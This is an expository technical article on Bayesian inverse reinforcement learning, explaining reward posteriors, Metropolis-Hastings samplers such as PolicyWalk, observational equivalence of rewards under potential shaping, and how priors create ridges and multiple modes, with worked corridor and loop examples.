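# Reward posteriors with several modes: equivalent reward functions and the samplers that miss some of them

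## Inferring a reward function as a probability problem

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer starts with a record of behaviour, or of choices between alternatives, and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Engineers have used IRL for robot navigation, autonomous driving and route planning in Google Maps, and more recently to infer what goals training has given a language model.

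Many reward functions usually fit the same record, so Bayesian inference returns a probability distribution over them, called the *reward posterior*. This distribution can have a single peak, several separate peaks, or long flat ridges, and the programs that explore it do not always find all of these peaks and ridges.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function R and a discount γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three cells. The cells are its states, and "left" and "right" are its actions. Every move succeeds, except that going left in the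 left-hand cell leaves the robot where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The *discount* γ makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right". The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there. Under "always go right" the middle cell has value 10 and the left-hand cell has value 9.

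The *optimal action value* Q\*(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a once in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the middle cell, going right gives 10. Going left gives nothing now and puts the robot in a cell worth 9, so Q\*(middle, left) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In general Q\* satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s,a) = E[ R + γ max_b Q\*(s',b) ],

where the expectation runs over the possible next states s'. Q\* appears on both sides, so computing it from a reward function takes an iterative procedure. This is the planning problem, and it is cheap in a corridor and expensive almost everywhere else.

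### Too many rewards fit

An IRL problem supplies everything in the model except the reward, together with a set D of demonstrations (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ), which record what the demonstrator did in which state. (Some methods also do without the transition probabilities.)

Suppose the robot in the corridor goes right. A prize of 10 at the end would explain this, but so would a penalty of 10/9 for every move and no prize, since going right ends the penalties soonest. Under the penalty, Q\*(middle, right) is −1.11 and Q\*(middle, left) is −3.01. The gap is 1.9, the same as with the prize, and the gap in the left-hand cell is 0.9 under both rewards. If the demonstrator's choices depend only on these gaps, no number of demonstrations will distinguish the prize from the penalty.

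Ramachandran and Amir made the same point in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) with a four-state example. The demonstrated action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator keeps returning to s1, which might mean that s1 is valuable, but might equally mean that s2 or s3 is, because s1 is the way to reach them.

Older IRL algorithms use an extra rule to pick one reward, such as choosing the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from alternative policies. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) gives two reasons why a single estimate is a problem. Several rewards explain the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, and any real set of demonstrations is finite, which adds further uncertainty. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou,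 Patel et al., 2025) argues that someone auditing a language model with one confident reward estimate cannot tell when the inferred objective is fragile.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The Bayesian version has three parts. The first is the *prior* P(R), which is how plausible each reward function is before seeing any data. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior over a bounded range when nothing else is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range for tasks with a few goal states.

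The *likelihood* gives the probability of the demonstrations if R were the true reward. The usual choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

P(D | R) = ∏ᵢ exp(αQ\*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(sᵢ,b)).

The sum on the bottom runs over all actions available in sᵢ, and Q\* is the optimal action value under R. The *posterior* then follows from Bayes' theorem:

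P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The transition probabilities do not appear because they are the same for every R and cancel.

The number α measures the demonstrator's reliability. In the middle cell of the corridor, where the gap is 1.9, a demonstrator with α = 0.1 goes right 55% of the time, one with α = 1 goes right 87% of the time, and one with α = 3 goes right 99.7% of the time. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. As α grows without limit, every observed choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as all the others (*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, 2020). The analyst usually fixes α in advance. Its value has meaning only relative to the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) found that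 rewards that fit the data badly still look plausible when α is too low, while even similar rewards get very different likelihoods when it is too high.

The sum over actions depends on R. Ramachandran and Amir wrote it as a constant, 1/Z, whereas Choi and Kim wrote it out in full in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Without the sum, a reward that raised the value of every action by 5 would score exp(5α) times higher for each observed action, although it would not change the agent's choices.

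Suppose the robot goes right from the middle cell three times, with α = 1, and three candidate rewards have equal prior probability: the prize, the charge, and no reward anywhere. The prize and the charge each give the data probability 0.87³ ≈ 0.66. Zero reward makes both actions equally good, so it gives the data probability 0.5³ ≈ 0.13. The posterior therefore puts about 9% on zero reward and splits the rest evenly between the prize and the charge, which these data cannot distinguish.

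*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an experiment. The demonstrator crossed a 3 × 3 grid to a corner that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, avoiding a neighbouring cell with a reward of −30. After 50 demonstrated steps, the posterior included both positive and mildly negative rewards for the corner, but the negative ones appeared only in combination with negative rewards in other cells. Separate error bars for each cell would not have shown that dependence.

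Sometimes the data are preferences. A person, or another model, looks at two trajectories τ_A and τ_B and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model gives the likelihood:

P(τ_B preferred to τ_A | R) = exp(αR(τ_B)) / [exp(αR(τ_A)) + exp(αR(τ_B))],

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Bou and colleagues applied this to language models. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, paired its completions with those of the original model for the same prompts, treated the less toxic model's completion as the preferred one, and inferred a posterior over the weights of a linear reward.

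### Why the posterior needs sampling

The denominator P(D) is the average of the likelihood over every reward function the prior allows. With one unknown number per state, this average is an integral with one dimension per state. Trying just ten values for each of 16 states would mean scoring 10¹⁶ reward functions. Each score also takes a lot of computation, because the Boltzmann likelihood contains Q\*, which requires solving a planning problem for that reward function. Preference likelihoods don't require planning, since R(τ) is a plain sum. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) computed the feature totals of each trajectory once, which made it practical to run 200,000 sampling steps.

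Sampling gets around the integral. A program draws reward functions so that each turns up in proportion to its posterior probability, and averages over the draws stand in for averages over the posterior. The basic method is *Metropolis-Hastings*, the oldest kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each draw depends only on the one before:

1. Start from some reward R.
2. Propose a new reward R′ from a distribution q(R′ | R), for example by adding a small random number to the reward of one state.
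3. Compute the acceptance probability, min{1, [P(D | R′) P(R′) q(R | R′)] / [P(D | R) P(R) q(R′ | R)]}.
4. Move to R′ with that probability and otherwise stay at R. Record the current reward either way, so that a refusal counts R once more.
5. Go back to step 2.

P(D) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio in step 3, so it cancels and we don't need to compute it. When proposals are equally likely in both directions, the q terms cancel too, leaving the likelihood times the prior at the new point, divided by the same product at the old point. The chain then always accepts a move to a point with higher posterior probability and sometimes accepts a move to a point with lower probability. In the corridor example, it would accept a proposed move from the prize to the zero reward with probability 0.125/0.658, or about 0.19, and would always accept the reverse move. In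 the long run it therefore spends about five times as long at the prize as at the zero reward, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

This guarantee holds only in the long run. The first draws depend on the starting point, and choosing the proposal size involves a trade-off, because the chain rejects most large jumps but small jumps produce draws that are very similar to one another.

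### PolicyWalk and its successors

Ramachandran and Amir's *PolicyWalk* is a Metropolis sampler that reduces the planning needed. It restricts rewards to a grid with spacing δ and tracks the current reward and its optimal policy. At each step it proposes a neighbouring grid point at random. For a fixed policy, action values are linear in the rewards, so the program can compute them for the proposed reward without planning from scratch. It then checks whether any action in any state now has a higher value than the policy's action. If none does, the old policy is still optimal. Otherwise, the program runs policy iteration, a planning method that keeps switching to better actions until no switch helps. It starts from the old policy, which is usually almost right, so a few rounds tend to be enough. The program then applies the Metropolis rule above to accept or reject the proposal. Ramachandran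 and Amir proved that the chain converges quickly under a uniform prior on suitably small rewards.

PolicyWalk still slows down badly as problems grow. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues measured its time per effective sample, a count of draws that discounts for the similarity between neighbouring ones. It took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144. Switching PolicyWalk to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, an MCMC method that uses the slope of the log posterior to propose distant but still probable points, cut the time at 144 states to 18 seconds. Their own sampler, ValueWalk, also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but it proposes values of Q\* rather than rewards and calculates the reward from the Bellman equation in one step, without planning. It took 0.77 seconds at 144 states.

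Other methods do without the single chain. A *particle method* keeps a population of candidate rewards and reweights, copies and moves them until the population approximates the posterior. A *variational fit* picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and adjusts its parameters to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chosen distribution and the posterior. Variational fits scale best. The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues learns a reward posterior for Atari games from raw pixels, a problem far too large for PolicyWalk.

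### One reward from many

Someone who needs a single reward can take the highest point of the posterior, called the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, or the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir called the posterior "typically multimodal" in 2007, meaning that it usually has several peaks. They therefore preferred the mean, since the highest peak may represent the whole distribution poorly. They also gave a theorem that supports using the mean to choose a policy, but they offered no proof or count to support their claim that the posterior usually has several peaks.

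Choi and Kim argued instead for using the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. They objected that the posterior mean averages over the entire space of rewards, including infinitely many that contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is best everywhere, and the demonstrations show it in every state. Only the two end rewards are unknown. The posterior mean made the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state even when the prior was centred on the true values, and in the two leftmost states when the prior was uniform. The MAP reward gave the right action everywhere under both priors.

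## Reward functions that explain the same behaviour, and the ridges they create

Two reward functions are *observationally equivalent* for some kind of data if every possible data set has the same probability under both:

P(D | R₁) = P(D | R₂) for every D.

All the rewards equivalent to a given one make up its *equivalence class*. More data of the same kind cannot separate rewards in the same class, because each new observation multiplies their likelihoods by the same factor. Whether two rewards are equivalent depends on what the observer sees. The prize and the penalty in the corridor are equivalent for an observer who sees only the robot's choices, but an observer who also saw the total reward of one run could tell them apart.

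Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out these classes for most of the data used in reward learning. They treat a data source as a function from a reward to everything an observer would know after unlimited data, such as the demonstrator's whole policy. They then list the changes to the reward that leave this output unchanged. The main ones are potential shaping, redistribution over successor states, positive scaling, and arbitrary changes to transitions that never occur.

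### Potential shaping

Shaping starts from a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward of each transition from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential must be 0 in any state that ends the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this change in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to give a learning agent hints. Designers often add bonuses for progress, and a careless bonus can teach the agent to go round in circles collecting it. With shaping, the agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later on leaving, and after discounting the two cancel. Ng et al. proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from positive rescaling, no other change has this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

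Consider a loop of two states, 1 and 2, with γ = 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other one. Only the move from 2 to 1 pays, and it pays 1. Now shape this reward with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

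A full cycle from state 1 is worth 0.9 under both rewards: 0 + 0.9 × 1 under the original and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) under the shaped one. The values match even though someone reading the last column would think that the agent strongly prefers entering state 2 to leaving it.

Shaping does not change behaviour because it shifts the values of both actions in a state by the same amount. Under the original reward, moving has a value of 4.74 in state 1 and 5.26 in state 2, while staying has a value of 4.26 in state 1 and 4.74 in state 2. Shaping leaves both values in state 1 unchanged and lowers both values in state 2 by 10. The gap between moving and staying is therefore 0.47 in state 1 and 0.53 in state 2 under either reward, so a Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 1 moves 62% of the time from state 1 and 63% from state 2.

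This works for any potential. Suppose Q\* solves the Bellman equation for R, and put Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) into the right-hand side of the equation for R′:

E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q\*(s′,b) − Φ(s′)) ] = Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s).

The two γΦ(s′) terms cancel. The equation has only one solution, so Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) is the optimal action value under R′. The values of all actions in s shift by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the factor exp(−αΦ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood.

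Conversely, if two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy at the same α, the expected rewards differ by exactly γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. The log ratio of two action probabilities in a state is α times the gap between the actions' values. Because the policies match, these gaps are the same under both rewards, so the two sets of action values differ only by some number for each state. If Φ(s) is that number, the Bellman equation gives the difference in expected rewards above. In the corridor, for example, a potential of 100/9 in the two non-final cells turns the prize into 10 − 100/9 = −10/9 and the reward for every other move into (0.9 − 1) × 100/9 = −10/9, which is the penalty.

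Economists knew this result before most machine learning researchers did. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. Economists use these models to infer the utilities behind choices such as which job to take. Kang shows that the models are mathematically the same as IRL with a *soft-optimal* demonstrator, one who maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random.

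For a soft-optimal demonstrator with policy π, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every compatible reward:

f(s) + λ log π(a | s) − γE[f(s′)],

where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus and f is any function of the state. With f = 0 and λ = 1, the reward for an action is just the log of its probability, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this as a simple representative of the class. A demonstrator who picks between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in every state is indistinguishable from one who receives −0.22 for the first action and −1.61 for the second and has no reason to care about the future. In general f is the value function of the reward it produces. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025)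 states the corresponding fact for policies that vary over time: whatever value function we choose, exactly one reward has that value function and produces the observed policy.

### Redistribution, scale and unreachable transitions

The demonstrator's choices give evidence only about the *expected* reward of an action. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, the demonstrated action is equally likely to lead to s2 and to s3. Adding 1 to the reward for landing in s2 and subtracting 1 from the reward for landing in s3 leaves the expected reward, and therefore the action values, unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*. It also allows any reward on impossible transitions, because they have probability zero and don't affect the average. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. The freedom to redistribute reward matters most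 when the agent later acts under different transition probabilities, which the section on decisions covers.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference to an agent who always picks the best action, but for a Boltzmann demonstrator it has the same effect as changing α. If the move from state 2 to state 1 gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, a demonstrator with α = 1 in state 1 would move 72% of the time instead of 62%. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore determines the scale of the reward only when α is known. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, treats rescaled rewards as equivalent only when the noise scale changes with them.

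According to the same review, adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the episode length is fixed. In a task that never ends, adding c everywhere is the same as shaping with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ). This equivalence fails in the corridor, where the potential has to be 0 at the end. If the robot gets an extra 2 for every move, finishing from the middle cell is worth 12, but wandering for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot never finishes.

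Finally, the demonstrations don't constrain rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach from its starting states. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, these are the only such transitions, because it eventually tries every action in every reachable state. An optimal demonstrator may avoid large parts of the environment. Rewards there can vary widely but not without limit, since a large enough reward would have made the demonstrator go there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for soft-optimal demonstrators from finite environments to very general state and action spaces, where the ambiguity is again shaping plus changes in places the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

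### Which data leave which changes open

The results of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, one fixed environment and a known discount. In the table, a "fragment" is a piece of a trajectory. A fragment can start in any state and have any length.

| Data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann policy in every state, known α | Shaping; redistribution |
| Trajectories of a Boltzmann demonstrator, known α | Shaping; redistribution; unreachable transitions |
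| Optimal policy, including all ties | Everything that keeps the same actions optimal, which includes shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| Exact total reward of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in the starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, known α | Shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, known α | Impossible transitions |
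| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | Positive scaling; shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; unreachable transitions; possibly more |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; impossible transitions; in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward function than noiseless ones. A perfect judge prefers a trajectory worth 1 to one worth 0 with the same certainty as it prefers a trajectory worth 2 to one worth 0. A Bradley-Terry judge with α = 1 makes the right choice 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. Skalse et al. point out that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times, and that other kinds of noise may not reveal any sizes.

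Comparisons between trajectory fragments can distinguish reward functions that no demonstration can. Suppose a judge compares two one-step fragments from the loop, one in which the agent stays in state 2 and one in which it moves from 2 to 1. The original reward gives them 0 and 1, so a judge with α = 1 prefers the move 73% of the time. The shaped reward gives them −1 and −9, so the judge prefers staying 99.97% of the time. Comparing complete trajectories from state 2 doesn't reveal the difference, because shaping lowers the return of every infinite trajectory that starts there by exactly 10. The strong result for fragments also requires comparisons between fragments of different lengths. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't reveal the constant.

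Demonstrations and comparisons can also complement each other. Comparing two trajectories that landed in different states can show how an action's expected reward divides between landing in s2 and landing in s3, which the demonstrator's choices cannot show. Comparisons of complete trajectories, however, leave some shaping undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two data sources distinguishes reward functions that the other cannot, combining them leaves a smaller class of reward functions than either leaves alone.

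### A free constant for every prompt

Reward models for language models learn from comparisons between two completions of the same prompt. Let R(x,y) be the score of completion y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂), so adding a constant c(x) to all the scores for that prompt leaves the probability unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first completion, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The constant can be different for every prompt, so a model that scores completions of 10,000 prompts has 10,000 constants that the comparisons do not determine.

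In shaping terms, the prompt is a starting state, the completion ends the episode, and the potential of the prompt is −c(x). The table's entry for complete trajectories requires the same potential in all starting states because a judge there may compare trajectories with different starts. Reward-model data normally compare only completions of the same prompt, so each prompt's constant can vary independently. If the reward is linear in some features, as in the work of Bou and colleagues on toxicity, the preferences carry no information about the weight of any feature that depends on the prompt alone.

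The same freedom turns up in belief updating. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, considers an agent with a baseline distribution P(x | y) over actions x in context y. A signal z arrives, and the agent shifts towards higher reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the baseline. Ortega asks what follows if this shift is exactly a Bayesian update within a single probability model. The answer is

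log [ P(x | y,z) / P(x | y) ] = α [ r_z(x | y) + V(x,y,z) − V(y,z) ],

where r_z is the reward, V(x,y,z) is the value once everything is known, and V(y,z) is the value of the context before the action. If the signal doubles the probability of an action and α = 1, the bracket must equal log 2, or 0.69. But adding the same number to the reward of every action in that context also adds it to V(y,z), and the bracket stays at 0.69. The updates reveal how much better one action is than another in a context, and never how good the context itself is. Ortega calls the assumptions deliberately strong, since most updates of this penalized kind only resemble Bayesian ones.

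### Planes, curves and cones

The loop is small enough to work out the shape of each class exactly. Write r₁₂ for the reward of moving from 1 to 2, r₁₁ for staying in 1, and so on. Always moving from state 1 is worth (r₁₂ + 0.9r₂₁)/0.19. Comparing this with staying once before moving on gives the gap in state 1, and the same calculation gives the gap in state 2:

g₁ = (r₁₂ + 0.9r₂₁)/1.9 − r₁₁,  g₂ = (r₂₁ + 0.9r₁₂)/1.9 − r₂₂.

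These formulas hold for every reward that makes always moving optimal.

The behaviour of a Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 1 gives g₁ = 0.474 and g₂ = 0.526. These are two linear equations in four unknown rewards, so the rewards that satisfy them form a two-dimensional plane. Raising Φ(2) by 1 adds 0.9 to r₁₂ and subtracts 1 from r₂₁ and 0.1 from r₂₂, which moves us along the plane in one direction. Raising Φ(1) moves us in another. In general, shaping produces an *affine subspace*, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the likelihood of a soft-optimal demonstrator in these terms.

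With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 expected rewards. If the task never ends, shaping has one free number per state, so the likelihood is constant in 100 directions. The other 300 directions correspond to the three independent action probabilities that demonstrations can reveal in each state. If the reward may also depend on the next state, there are 40,000 numbers to infer, but the demonstrations still fix only 300 combinations of them.

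Restricting the form of the reward removes some of these directions. According to Kang, rewards that depend on the state alone are known up to a constant if only constant potentials keep the shaped reward independent of the action. The loop meets this condition because the two actions in each state lead to different states, and the potential would have to be the same in both. If we knew that the reward depended only on the current state, one flat direction would remain instead of two. Economists often remove all the freedom by setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. This is a form of *gauge fixing*, covered later with the other methods.

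When α is also unknown, the demonstrations determine αg₁ and αg₂ but not g₁ or g₂ alone. A payoff of 1 with α = 1, a payoff of 2 with α = 0.5 and a payoff of 10 with α = 0.1 all fit equally well. If we plot the size of the reward against α, these points lie on a curve along which αR is constant. The curve has only one branch because multiplying a reward by a negative number would reverse the agent's preferences. Each point on the curve has its own plane of shaped rewards.

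An optimal demonstrator who always moves reveals less again: g₁ and g₂ are both positive. The set of rewards that satisfy these two inequalities is a *convex cone*. Adding two of its members gives another member, and so does multiplying one by a positive number. For a general environment, Skalse and his co-authors express the condition with a function Ψ of the state, which acts as the new value function:

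E[ R(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

with equality exactly when a is one of the optimal actions in s. Everything here is linear in R and Ψ. If R₁ satisfies the condition with Ψ₁ and R₂ satisfies it with Ψ₂, then R₁ + R₂ satisfies it with Ψ₁ + Ψ₂, which proves that the set is a convex cone. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell had already characterized the set in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state, in the paper that formally introduced the IRL problem.

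Each of these shapes is connected, meaning that we can get from any member to any other without leaving the class. For example, the reward with Φ(2) = 5 lies between the two rewards of the loop. It gives 4.5 for moving from 1 to 2, −4 for moving back and −0.5 for staying in 2. Every reward on the straight line between the two, including this one, predicts the same 62% and 63%. The likelihood therefore has no *barrier* along the line, that is, no drop separating one explanation from another.

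The cone, however, depends on knowing the optimal actions in every state. If the demonstrator never visits some states, the values of those states involve a maximum over unobserved actions, so the condition on R is no longer a list of linear inequalities.

### Other ways of discounting

Most IRL work assumes exponential discounting, the γ^t rule used so far. Psychologists often find that people's behaviour is better described by *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the theory to such agents. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home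 for 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

A *naïve* agent buys the membership and then goes home, because it plans afresh in each state without expecting to change its mind. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys. For Boltzmann versions of both, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the action values up to a number Φ(s) for each state, as in the exponential case. The corresponding rewards have no simple formula and must be built backwards from the end of the task, so the results cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. The reward built this way changes continuously with Φ, so the classes are still connected, although for a naïve agent the surface can bend where a change in the reward alters the agent's plan.

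The equivalence holds only for the discounting that the demonstrator used. The loop shows this even with exponential discounting. If the agent uses γ = 0.5 with the two rewards in the table, moving from state 2 is still optimal under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, staying in state 2 for ever has a discounted return of −2, while moving gives −9 now and leads to a state with value 8, for a return of −9 + 0.5 × 8 = −5, so the agent stays. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for almost any environment in which the agent has some control. If the demonstrator discounts the next step by a factor other than γ, then for every reward there is another that explains the demonstrator's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under γ.

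### What fixes the position along a ridge

A set of rewards with constant likelihood appears in the posterior as a *ridge*. For two equivalent rewards, the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem cancel:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

Along the ridge, the posterior has the same shape as the prior, whatever the data. If the prior is uniform between −10 and 10, the ridge is level and ends where any of the rewards reaches −10 or 10. If the prior is uniform over all real numbers, the ridge never ends, so the posterior has an infinite integral and cannot be normalized.

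A Gaussian prior makes the ridge highest at the point nearest the prior mean. Suppose each of the four rewards in the loop has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the demonstrations have fixed both gaps exactly. The highest point then gives 0.25 for either move, −0.22 for staying in state 1 and −0.28 for staying in state 2. A MAP estimate would return this reward rather than the original because it is the smallest one that fits. The original reward has 99.6% of the peak density, and the shaped reward with its 9 and −9 has 44%. If we reduce the prior's standard deviation to 1 with the same demonstrations, the original reward falls to 69% of the peak density and the shaped one to practically zero.

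More data make the ridge narrower but not shorter. After 100 observed choices in state 1, the standard error of g₁ is about 0.21, and after 10,000 it is about 0.02. The spread along the ridge is 10 in both cases, because only the prior limits it. Sampling therefore gets harder as data accumulate, because the sampler needs smaller steps to stay on the ridge but must travel just as far.

With noiseless data, the ridge can have zero width. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) reports this in a related problem, where an agent sees its rewards and infers Q\*. If the rewards contain no noise, the posterior lies on a surface of zero thickness and has no ordinary density. Ho, Singh and Guo loosened the likelihood to make sampling easier, but the looser posterior could then give substantial probability to decision rules that may never reach the goal.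 The exact posterior excludes those rules.

### Convergence to a class

Bayesian statisticians usually want a posterior to concentrate on the true parameter as the data grow. A posterior with a ridge can at best concentrate on the true reward's equivalence class. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *KD-BIRL* that their method's posterior does this, and described the result as the first guarantee of its kind in Bayesian IRL.

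KD-BIRL avoids computing Q\* during sampling by using a collection of training tasks with known rewards and recorded expert behaviour. It estimates the likelihood of an action under a candidate reward from what experts did under similar rewards, using kernel density estimation to give nearby examples more weight. The proof has two parts. First, the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as the number of training samples grows, if the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards, the true densities are smooth, and the kernels narrow slowly enough. Second, as the number of demonstrations on the new task also grows, the posterior probability goes to zero for the set of rewards whose predictions differ from the true reward's by more than any chosen amount. This part assumes that the possible rewards form a closed and bounded set and that the prior gives positive probability to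 rewards whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the true reward's.

The theorem gives no rate, so it does not determine how many demonstrations are enough. It also does not cover how probability is distributed within the class, where the prior still has an effect however many demonstrations there are.

The experiments fit this picture only loosely. In a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in one corner, the posterior mean would still lead an agent to that corner, but it gave wrong rewards to some other cells. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating 25 rewards with kernels. In a 2 × 2 grid, the posterior was tightly concentrated around the true reward, more so than the posterior from Ramachandran and Amir's method. But the training data for that grid came from only two reward functions, far less coverage than the theorem requires, so the tight posterior is not evidence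 that the demonstrations alone identified the reward.

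## How separate modes arise

In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, the demonstrator always chooses the same action. Three different reward functions can explain this, one with a high reward at s1, one at s2 and one at s3. If the demonstrator is optimal and we know its action in every state, all three belong to one convex cone of compatible rewards, so they need not give the posterior three separate peaks.

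Every weighted average of rewards in the cone is also in the cone, so a reward that is moderately high at both s1 and s2 explains the behaviour as well as either of the original rewards. Under a uniform prior, all these rewards have the same posterior density, so no region of lower density separates them. The example therefore does not support Ramachandran and Amir's remark that the posterior is typically multimodal.

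The argument requires observing the whole policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines compatible rewards more generally as those that give the observed action the highest Q\* in every state of some chosen set. If the set leaves out some states, the average of two compatible rewards may not be compatible. This can produce separate peaks, but so can the prior alone.

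### Priors that favour extremes

Suppose a path crosses two cells with rewards R₁ and R₂, and the data show only that R₁ + R₂ = 10. The likelihood is constant along this line, so the prior determines where the posterior peaks.

With independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, the posterior has one peak, at (5, 5). The log density of a Gaussian falls with the square of the reward, so rewards of 5 and 5 lower it by 25 + 25 = 50 units, while rewards of 0 and 10 lower it by 100. With Laplace priors, the log density falls in proportion to the size of the reward, so both pairs lower it by the same amount, and the posterior is flat along the line between (0, 10) and (10, 0).

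A standard Cauchy prior has a density proportional to 1/(1 + R²). It looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, so one large reward is less surprising than two medium ones. If we write R₁ = 5 + d and R₂ = 5 − d, the posterior density along the line is proportional to

1 / [(1 + R₁²)(1 + R₂²)] = 1 / (d⁴ − 48d² + 676).

The denominator is 676 at the midpoint and falls to 100 at d² = 24, so the posterior has two peaks, near (0.1, 9.9) and (9.9, 0.1). Each peak is 6.76 times as high as the midpoint, which is a barrier of 1.9 nats. Two peaks appear whenever the total is greater than 2, and they become more distinct as the total grows. With a total of 100, each peak is about 625 times as high as the midpoint.

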